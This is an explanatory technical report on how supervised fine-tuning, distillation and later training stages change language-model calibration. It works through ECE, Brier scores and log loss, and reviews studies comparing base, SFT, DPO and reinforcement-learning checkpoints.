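# How supervised fine-tuning and distillation change the calibration of language models

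## Calibration, supervised fine-tuning and distillation explained

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Forecasts of an 80% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days that get that forecast, so one dry day does not refute them. Calibration matters most to people who act on probabilities. If acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as passing over a right one, it makes sense to act only above 80% confidence, as Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) work out in their survey of the field, *Classifier Calibration*. The rule fails if answers given with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time.

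Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The answers may come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. When a model supplies the training signal, the procedure is a form of distillation. This further training changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, so it can change calibration even when accuracy stays the same.

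Written as a formula, calibration requires that for every confidence level $c$

$$P(\text{the answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

Calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of questions, so a model may be calibrated on trivia but not on mathematics. It is also distinct from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and assigns 50% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The simplest measure of miscalibration is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy and is positive when the model is overconfident.

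### Three kinds of confidence

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For example, a model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" might answer "Canberra" in two tokens, "Can" with probability 0.4 and "berra" with probability 0.9 (these numbers are invented).

Answer probability is a measure of confidence computed from these token probabilities. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of that exact string. Products shrink as answers get longer, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which here is $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. In a multiple-choice version of the question, answer probability would be the probability of the letter beside "Canberra". Both measures depend on the text before the answer, so the same word can have a different probability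 after the bare question than after a prompt that also asks for a confidence estimate.

The string "Canberra" has a low probability partly because the model could have written "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Sampling confidence removes this effect. One puts the question to the model many times, groups the answers by meaning and takes the share of the largest group. If 16 of 20 samples name Canberra and 4 name Sydney, sampling confidence is 0.8. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the underlying quantity with a function $B$ that maps every possible answer $z$ to a class of meaning. The probability of class $k$ for a question $x$ is then

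$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x),$$

the sum over all the wordings that fall into the class. In practice a second language model does the grouping.

Stated confidence is the text a model writes, such as "95%", when the prompt asks how likely its answer is to be correct. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that this output is a sequence of tokens, such as "Confidence: 80%", and that developers do not ordinarily train models to state their confidence accurately.

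So the same model's confidence in the same answer is 0.36, 0.6, 0.8 or 0.95, depending on the measure. If answers of this sort are right 80% of the time, the sampling confidence is calibrated, the stated confidence is too high and both versions of the answer probability are too low. Fine-tuning can also affect these measures differently. Training a model to reply in single words shifts probability from the long wordings to the short one, which raises the answer probability of "Canberra" but can leave the sampling confidence unchanged.

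### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

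$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.75, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. Accuracy in the second bin is 0.6, so there is no gap.

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$$

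$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{45(0.1)^2 + 15(0.9)^2 + 24(0.4)^2 + 16(0.6)^2}{100} = \frac{22.2}{100} = 0.222$$

More than half of the Brier total, 12.15 of 22.2, comes from the 15 wrong answers given at 0.9. (Some authors, Silva Filho and colleagues among them, sum the squared differences over all the possible classes, which doubles the figure when there are only two.)

The overconfidence gap is also 0.09, since mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.69, but the two measures agree only because no bin is underconfident. If 33 of the 40 answers at 0.6 had been right, accuracy would have been 0.78 and the overconfidence gap zero, but the ECE would have risen to 0.18. Merging the two bins would then have reduced the ECE to zero, because the underconfidence in one would have cancelled the overconfidence in the other. ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins.

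ECE also does not measure whether a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigned a confidence of 0.69 to all 100 answers would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this ability to distinguish answers, and it is the sum of two parts. Calibration loss measures the distance between confidence and observed accuracy, here $0.6 \times 0.15^2 = 0.0135$. Refinement loss, here 0.2085, is what remains after correcting the confidence in the two groups to 0.75 and 0.6, and it falls only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. The survey therefore recommends reporting ECE together with a score like the Brier score.

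### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

An SFT example consists of a prompt $x$ and a target answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The training loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the target tokens before position $t$. The prompt's own tokens carry no loss. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, describe the task as a classification problem at each position of the answer, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes.

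For the target "Canberra" and the probabilities above, the loss is $-\ln 0.4 - \ln 0.9 = 0.916 + 0.105 = 1.02$, which equals $-\ln 0.36$. The sum of the token losses is the negative log probability of the whole answer.

The effect of one training step is easiest to see in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's current probability, minus 1 if it is the target. A step therefore raises the target token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The upward push on "Can" is strong when its probability is 0.4 and weak at 0.99, but it reaches zero only at exactly 1. The formula does not depend on whether the target answer is true, so a false sentence in the training data gets the same push as a true one.

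### Log loss as a proper scoring rule

A loss that always pushes towards certainty on the example at hand might seem bound to produce overconfidence. It need not, because different examples push in different directions. Suppose that 70% of the training answers to a certain kind of question begin with "yes" and 30% with "no". If the model assigns probability $p$ to "yes", its expected loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p).$$

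This comes to 0.765 at $p = 0.9$, 0.693 at $p = 0.5$, and 0.611 at $p = 0.7$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the only minimum is at $p = 0.7$, and the same calculation works for any other proportion.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasting the true distribution gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast scores as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) is the standard treatment. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper. ECE is not, as the model that assigns 0.69 to every answer shows. Log loss has the further advantage of needing only the probability of the text that occurred. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, say log loss dominates language modelling for this reason, since nobody can compute a score over every possible sentence.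 They also note that a model with the true probability for each next token has the true probability for whole sequences, because the token probabilities multiply.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the training examples come from. In the example, 0.7 is how often the writers of the training answers say "yes". That may differ from how often "yes" is correct, and it may not hold for the questions that users later ask.

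It also concerns expected loss, whereas training minimises the loss on a finite sample. If the sample has only one answer to each question, that answer has a frequency of 1, and a large enough model can lower its training loss by memorising the example and moving the probability towards 1. This overfitting makes the model overconfident on new questions. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that training lowers the loss on the training data, but calibration depends on the loss on fresh data. The two losses are nearly the same in pretraining, where a model may see each of an enormous number of texts only once. SFT datasets are far smaller (the Alpaca set that Shao and colleagues used has 52,000 examples), and developers often train on them several times.

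A model can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data if it cannot represent the right probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of fitting logistic regression, which can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, to data where the true probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The curve with the lowest log loss is badly calibrated. They prove that a model is calibrated if no remapping of its confidence values could reduce its expected loss. The model in the worked example does not meet this condition, because changing every 0.9 to 0.75 would cut the expected log loss on those answers from 0.655 to 0.562. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that models tend to make such easy improvements during long pretraining, which would explain why base models tend to be well calibrated. Their argument is partly conjecture, and it requires that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before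 it starts to write one.

### The stages of training

Developers usually train language models through pretraining, SFT, preference optimization and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, although they sometimes skip, merge or repeat stages.

- **Pretraining** minimises log loss on the next token over a very large collection of text.
- **SFT** applies the same loss to chosen example answers. Instruction tuning is SFT on varied requests paired with good answers, but some papers use the name for everything that follows pretraining.
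- **Preference optimization** trains on judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict the judgments and the language model then trains to score well on it; direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves.
- **Reinforcement learning with checkable answers** has the model attempt problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, and rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check.

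The usual forms of preference optimization and reinforcement learning do not minimise log loss on samples from a fixed distribution, so the argument from proper scoring rules does not apply to them. If one answer earns a higher reward than all others, expected reward is highest when the model gives that answer probability 1, even if it was initially uncertain whether the answer was correct. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, which limits this effect.

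Any training stage after pretraining can update all of a model's weights or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train fewer parameters, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them.

### Forms of distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on a signal from another, the teacher. In soft-label distillation the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p_\theta$ for the student's, and $c_t$ for the prompt plus the text so far, the loss is

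$$-\sum_{a} q(a \mid c_t)\log p_\theta(a \mid c_t) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

summed over all tokens $a$ in the vocabulary. The entropy $H(q)$ does not depend on the student, so training reduces only the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's. The minimum lies at the teacher's probabilities, whether or not those are calibrated.

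Sampled-answer distillation is SFT on teacher-generated text, and it doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities. It would have the same minimum as soft-label distillation if it used unlimited, unfiltered samples from the teacher's own distribution. But a student that sees only one answer per question learns much less about the other answers the teacher could have given.

In both cases the student trains on text it did not write. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution; the teacher's original solution does not show how to continue from there. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and is trained using the probabilities the teacher assigns to it. Many versions minimise the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, which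 penalises the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little. A student too small to copy the teacher exactly will tend to spread its probability over the teacher's alternatives under the forward divergence and concentrate it on one of them under the reverse.

Self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher often gets extra information, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions without it.

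Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also trains a model on its own output, but through plain SFT. The model generates several answers to each question, a filter removes those judged wrong or poor, and the rest become training examples. This can lead to sharpening, in which the model puts more probability on answers that were already likely.

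## Comparing a model before and after each stage of training

Chat models are usually worse calibrated than the base models they come from. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) were two early reports that found this on multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues summarise this work as showing that base models tend to be calibrated on such questions and that RLHF often makes their calibration worse.

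RLHF normally comes after SFT, so the difference in calibration between a base model and its finished chat version includes the effects of both. Researchers can separate these effects by measuring calibration at the checkpoint saved after SFT, before any further training. They can also train copies of one model with different methods and compare their calibration.

### Six base models and their chat versions

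*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat ("instruct") versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and confidence was the probability the model assigned to each option letter as the answer.

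Chat models normally receive their input in a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Base models don't use one, so a difference between a base model and its instruct version could come from the format as well as the training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore tested each instruct model twice, once with the base model's plain text prompt and once with the chat template. The table gives the ECE in each condition, and the last column gives the instruct model's error rate with the template.

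| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |

With the same prompt, ECE was on average 0.131 higher for the instruct model than for the base model. Adding the template raised it by another 0.027, so the change in weights accounts for about five sixths of the total increase. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with the change in weights and by another 1.1 with the template.

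The models varied widely around these averages. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 70B lost 0.022, while Gemma 3 4B lost 0.322. In all three families, the smaller model lost more than the larger one.

The error rate is a useful comparison because a model that gave 100% confidence to every answer it chose would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Both Gemma models are about there, and Qwen3 4B is close. The two Llama models are roughly halfway. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE and Brier score as covering all four options of each question, but the figures fit the chosen answer alone. With 58% accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options cannot exceed about 0.36, and the one they report for Gemma 3 4B with the template is 0.416.)

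The study cannot show which stage of training worsened calibration. The developers put the instruct models through SFT and later stages before releasing them, and the study includes no checkpoints from between those stages.

The chat template seems to matter more when a model has to write the answer itself. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several pairs of base and instruct models 22,267 trivia questions and counted high-confidence errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The base version of Mistral-7B made 63 such errors, while its instruct version made 864 with a bare prompt and 1,630 with the chat template. The corresponding counts were 18, 108 and 637 for Llama 3 8B, and 92, 378 and 924 for Qwen3 8B.

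In Huang and colleagues' counts, the step from the bare prompt to the template contributes about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. These counts don't support their conclusion well that the weights account for most of the increase. The other step, from the base model to the instruct model with the bare prompt, doesn't isolate the effect of the weights either, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the instruct models' bare prompt included none.

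### The same answer attributed to the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested three ways of asking a model how confident it is. In two of them, the model states its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". In the third, P(True), they ask the model whether a given answer is correct and record the probability of the token "true".

For each question, the researchers showed the model all four options, one at a time, in two kinds of conversation. In one, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given that answer. In the other, it appeared in the user's message with the question. The researchers then asked for the model's confidence that the answer was correct.

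The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a consistent model's confidences in them would add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options were in the assistant's turn, and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message.

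The same pattern appeared on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without the answer options. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, where the difference in ECE was between 0.077 and 0.113. The pattern is the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had good reason to give. But the experimenters placed the options there, and the model would have chosen at most one of the four, so the effect must come from the attribution rather than from any memory of working out the answer. In the percentage version, the wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may have contributed.

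The experiment mainly shows a problem with measuring the effect of SFT. Moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's message reduces a chat model's overconfidence without changing its weights, so part of that overconfidence depends on where the answer appears. If researchers test the base model with a plain prompt and the chat model in the assistant's turn, they attribute this effect of position to training.

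Base models' probabilities are well calibrated, but the models are poorly calibrated when asked to state their confidence. When the six base models had to judge all four options and give their confidence as a percentage, their ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. The instruct models did worse on the same task, with ECEs from 0.21 to 0.71.

### Why log loss should leave no easy correction unmade

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that long training on log loss leaves no easy way to reduce the loss further, which is also a reason to expect SFT to harm calibration less than the later stages do. Suppose a model has a sampling confidence of 70% on a certain group of questions, but its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. An easy improvement is to multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64 on those questions and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers confidence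 from 0.7 to 0.6, and it lowers the expected log loss for the most common answer against all others from 0.696 to 0.673.

Turning this into a theory of language models requires three claims, and some are better supported than others. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove the first, that a model is calibrated exactly when no such gains are available. Their proof takes the earlier result on remapping confidence values and extends it to sampling confidence. They also prove an approximate version, in which a nearly calibrated model has almost nothing to gain, and vice versa.

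The claim that pretraining leaves no easy gains behind is an assumption, though *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2024) gives it some support. The paper proves that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then the lowest-loss network of a slightly larger size has none of those corrections left to make. Training may not find that lowest-loss network.

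The remaining claim is that a language model can easily learn the correction. This is not obvious, because the model writes one token at a time. To make every wording of "Paris" a little less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on, before the rest of the sentence is written. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could do this if the model can compute, at each point in the answer, how likely it is to end up giving its most likely answer. They leave open whether training would find this addition.

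This means a model should be calibrated where it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, a condition one can test without knowing the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters to make that prediction for five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. Calibration was good where the adapters predicted well. It was poor when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The adapters also predicted badly in that case, presumably because the answers could not be predicted before the reasoning was done. The base models were underconfident there, since their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

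This argument also applies to SFT, which minimises the same loss as pretraining, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be calibrated after SFT. They don't expect this after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with checkable answers, although their theory doesn't rule it out.

However, the limits of log loss described in the previous section matter more for SFT than for pretraining. A pretraining corpus is so large and varied that most test questions resemble something in it, whereas a set of example conversations may contain few trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers watch the loss on held-out text during training and stop before it starts to rise. They contrast this with image classifiers, which developers often keep training as long as the error rate improves, sometimes making them badly overconfident. SFT on a small dataset could also make a model overconfident.

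### Mistral-7B after SFT and after DPO

To measure sampling confidence, Nakkiran and colleagues gave each model a prompt with five worked examples and drew 50 answers to every question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For the trivia questions, they used a second model (Qwen3-14B) to group the answers by meaning, and counted the tested model as correct if the largest group matched the reference answer. They summarised the results with a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over neighbouring confidence values and so avoids hard boundaries between bins.

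The study included more than 650 evaluations of this kind, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated in almost every case, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many instruct models were overconfident.

Three of the models were Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same model after SFT on example conversations, and the SFT model after a further round of DPO. Comparing them makes it possible to look at SFT separately. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were both better calibrated. In this comparison, the SFT model's calibration was therefore closer to the base model's than to the DPO model's, as the theory would suggest.

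The comparison of finished chat models lacks this kind of evidence. But the evidence comes from a single line of models with one SFT dataset, and it uses only sampling confidence, which ignores differences in wording, and wording is one of the things SFT changes most.

### Tülu 3 from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Tülu 3 is a family of models built on Llama 3.1 whose developers published the training data and the checkpoint after each stage. Huang and colleagues tested all four checkpoints of the 8B version on their 22,267 trivia questions. They didn't report ECE for the separate stages, but their counts allow a rough check of calibration at high confidence. A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence.

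| Checkpoint | Share of answers at 0.95 or above | Wrong answers among them | Percentage wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 28.4% | 852 | 13% |

The base model passed this check. After SFT, the model gave more than twice as many highly confident answers, and the percentage of them that were wrong doubled. DPO and reinforcement learning increased both figures further. Across the three stages, the error rate among highly confident answers rose by nine percentage points and the number of highly confident errors rose by 789. In this line of models, SFT accounted for about four of those points and 195 of those errors, less than the two later stages combined.

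The paper's counts of high-confidence errors vary between tables. The same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 38 in another table and 23 in a third, and the counts for Qwen3 8B also vary by a factor of about two. The 258 errors after SFT exceed all three counts for the base model, so high-confidence errors probably increased after SFT, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's distribution over the first token of its answer, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when the model is certain of one. It fell from 3.63 to 2.82 with SFT, nearly half of the total fall, and then to 2.15 and 1.94. The lower entropy shows that the model's probabilities became more concentrated, but it isn't by itself evidence of miscalibration. A model that knows more answers, or has learned to reply with just a name, will also have lower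 entropy at the first token.

Huang and colleagues made the same measurements on Zephyr, another model built from Mistral-7B by SFT and then DPO, where the effect of SFT is hard to interpret. High-confidence errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall probably has little to do with better calibration. The base model answered in about 3 tokens, while the SFT model used 10 to 12 because it had learned to write whole sentences. Many words in a sentence could easily have been different, so few sentences reach an average confidence of 0.95 per token. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model made more confident errors than the base model.

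In the Zephyr models, first-token entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. Huang and colleagues treat this as a measure that doesn't depend on answer length. But a full-sentence answer often starts with a word like "The", so its first token reflects a choice of phrasing rather than of fact. SFT also slightly narrowed the logit gap between the two most likely first tokens, from 1.59 to 1.47, even though it lowered entropy. DPO then widened the gap to 3.85.

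The two sets of results on models derived from Mistral-7B are therefore compatible, and both include a large change at the DPO stage. Sampling confidence, which groups sentences by meaning, is the better measure for models that answer in sentences, and by that measure SFT harmed calibration comparatively little. Answer length less easily explains the Tülu results, since Tülu's answers stayed at about three tokens throughout. Those results suggest that SFT can itself produce overconfidence, at least among a model's highest-confidence answers.

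Huang and colleagues attribute this to the SFT loss, arguing that it penalises a spread-out distribution because each training example puts all the probability on one token. That explanation is incomplete. As the "yes" and "no" example in the previous section showed, log loss produces overconfidence only when combined with something else, such as overfitting or a difference between the training answers and the test questions.

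### SFT and other methods from the same starting point

Each training stage uses different data, so comparing successive checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A larger change after DPO, for example, might come from the preference data rather than the DPO loss. *Know When You're Wrong (2026)* addresses this by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT and with DPO on the same examples. The correct labels were the targets for SFT and the preferred answers for DPO. The rejected answer in each DPO pair was a randomly chosen wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty string. The SFT model was well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning both made calibration worse.

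A small calculation shows how far apart the two losses can pull a model on identical data. Take again the questions for which 70% of the training answers are "yes", where SFT leads towards a probability of 0.7. For DPO the same labels become pairs, 70% with "yes" preferred to "no" and 30% the other way round. The expected DPO loss is

$$-0.7\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta) - 0.3\ln\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the log odds of "yes" against "no" since the start of training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The minimum lies where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$, so $\Delta = \ln(7/3)/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the experiment, $\Delta$ is about 17. A model that started at even odds would end up favouring "yes" by about 23 million to one.

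Training normally stops long before it reaches this point, but every step leads towards it. If the labels all agree, there is no finite minimum. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the same preference data. ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

The experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct is somewhat artificial because developers don't usually collect preferences between an answer and an empty string. Its result does agree with *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs (2026)*, which compares SFT with GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score better than the rest. Both methods raised accuracy. GRPO raised it more but left the model overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration,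 even on data unlike the training set.

In 64 sampled solutions per question, the starting model tended to give its final decision a very high probability once it had written out its reasoning. The paper uses this to explain the GRPO result. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model already produces, so if nearly all of them end in near certainty, rewarding the correct ones will not teach the model to be less certain.

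Both comparisons tested SFT under favourable conditions. The models were trained on correct labels for well-defined tasks, which is close to the situation in which log loss guarantees calibration. Instruction tuning for a general chat model is further from that situation because its example answers cover all kinds of requests. The experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct also started with a model that had already been through post-training, so it shows that SFT can leave such a model well calibrated but gives little evidence about how SFT affects a base model.

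## Why the effect differs between datasets and tasks

SFT worsens calibration in some experiments and improves it in others, even though the loss function is the same. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of what affects the result in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B, varying the example answers, the share of weights trained and the number of epochs (passes over the data).

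### Machine-written and volunteer-written answers

Zhu and colleagues trained for three epochs on samples of equal size from two datasets. One was Alpaca, which a GPT-3 model generated by expanding 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 instructions with answers. The other was a set of 11,000 English instructions and answers from OpenAssistant, a project in which thousands of volunteers wrote conversations.

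Three tests measured answer probability. In one, the model predicted a single token at a random position in a passage from the Pile, a large collection of English text. In another, it predicted the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage. The third was MMLU, with five worked examples before each question.

SFT generally raised ECE. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it the most, and fine-tuning on OpenAssistant raised it less. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model had a lower ECE than LLaMA-7B after the first epoch, but its ECE rose quickly in the next two. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, which suggests ECE rose mainly because the models became more confident. Zhu and colleagues plot the ECEs in a bar chart without printing the values, so their study is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size.

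Zhu and colleagues think this happens because Alpaca is too uniform. Its 52,000 examples were generated from 175 tasks, so many are similar in format and content. To check this, they represented each answer's meaning numerically and plotted the results in two dimensions. The Alpaca answers formed dense clusters, while the OpenAssistant answers were spread more evenly. They acknowledge that they link this difference to calibration mostly on intuition.

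The two datasets differ in more than variety. Machine-written text may also be easier to predict than text written by people. Suppose, as an invented example, that the most likely next word is right 80% of the time in Alpaca's answers but only 60% of the time in human writing. A model that learns to assign that word a probability of 0.8 is calibrated on Alpaca but overconfident by 0.2 on human writing, which makes up most of the Pile and Wikipedia tests. This would happen even if the machine-written answers covered a very wide range of subjects. Having people write new answers to Alpaca's instructions could separate the two explanations, but Zhu and colleagues did not try this.

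### More epochs and fewer trainable weights

Calibration got worse with more training in almost all of Zhu and colleagues' SFT runs. In the same study, longer pretraining improved calibration or kept it good in Pythia, a series of base models with public checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and variety of the pretraining data. This explanation fits the account of overfitting in the first section.

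In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, LoRA avoided most of the harm to calibration. It trained about 4 million parameters, compared with nearly 7 billion in full fine-tuning. The LoRA models were better calibrated in all three tests, and their ECE often changed by only about 0.001 as training continued. On MMLU, LoRA training on Alpaca at first reduced ECE below LLaMA-7B's.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to an Alpaca model and found no significant further loss of calibration, whereas calibration changed greatly after DPO in the Zephyr and Tülu models. They used LoRA for the RLHF stage, and LoRA had also barely changed calibration during SFT, so their result may reflect the small number of trainable weights more than any property of RLHF.

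Later comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning have mixed results. *HypeLoRA* (2026) tested both on RoBERTa-large, an older model that classifies text instead of writing it. LoRA had a lower ECE and Brier score on two language-understanding tasks, while full fine-tuning had a lower ECE on two others. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning gave much better calibration when RoBERTa judged whether one sentence follows from another. The ECE was 0.018 after full fine-tuning and about 0.15 with each of two LoRA settings, but these figures come from a single random seed.

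The LoRA models in that experiment were probably underconfident. Their mean confidences were 0.80 and 0.76, compared with 0.96 after full fine-tuning. If a model with a mean confidence of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.15 is overconfident at every confidence level, or underconfident at every level, its accuracy is 0.65 or 0.95 respectively, and 0.65 would be very poor for RoBERTa on this task.

LoRA may keep a model closer to its starting point than full fine-tuning does in the same number of epochs, which could explain both sets of results. Staying close helps if the model starts out well calibrated and the new data have little to do with the test, as with LLaMA-7B, but hurts if the model has not yet learned the labels and needs to become more confident, as with a new classifier.

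Models fine-tuned with LoRA can also become overconfident. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six commonsense benchmarks, and the model was most prone to overconfidence on the benchmark with the smallest training set.

### Whether confidence ranks the answers correctly

Many developers use SFT to prepare a model for one task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) studies this with three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about a short passage (SQuAD) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers trained six models, from the small BART-base to Qwen2.5-14B, on 7,000 to 10,000 examples per task. They computed twelve confidence scores for each model and task, 216 combinations in all.

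Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). One discards a model's answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and plots the average quality of the answers that remain. If confidence is informative, the average rises as the weak answers go. PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for discarding at random and for discarding in order of true quality:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

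A PRR of 1 means that confidence ranks the answers correctly, and 0 means that it ranks them no better than chance. The researchers chose PRR because translations vary in quality by degree, whereas ECE requires each answer to be either right or wrong.

PRR depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it does not measure calibration as this report defines it. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidence 0.7 and 0.6 and two wrong ones with 0.4 and 0.3. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy of 0.5, and its PRR is 1. If training changes the four values to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the PRR is still 1, but the overconfidence gap rises from 0 to 0.475.

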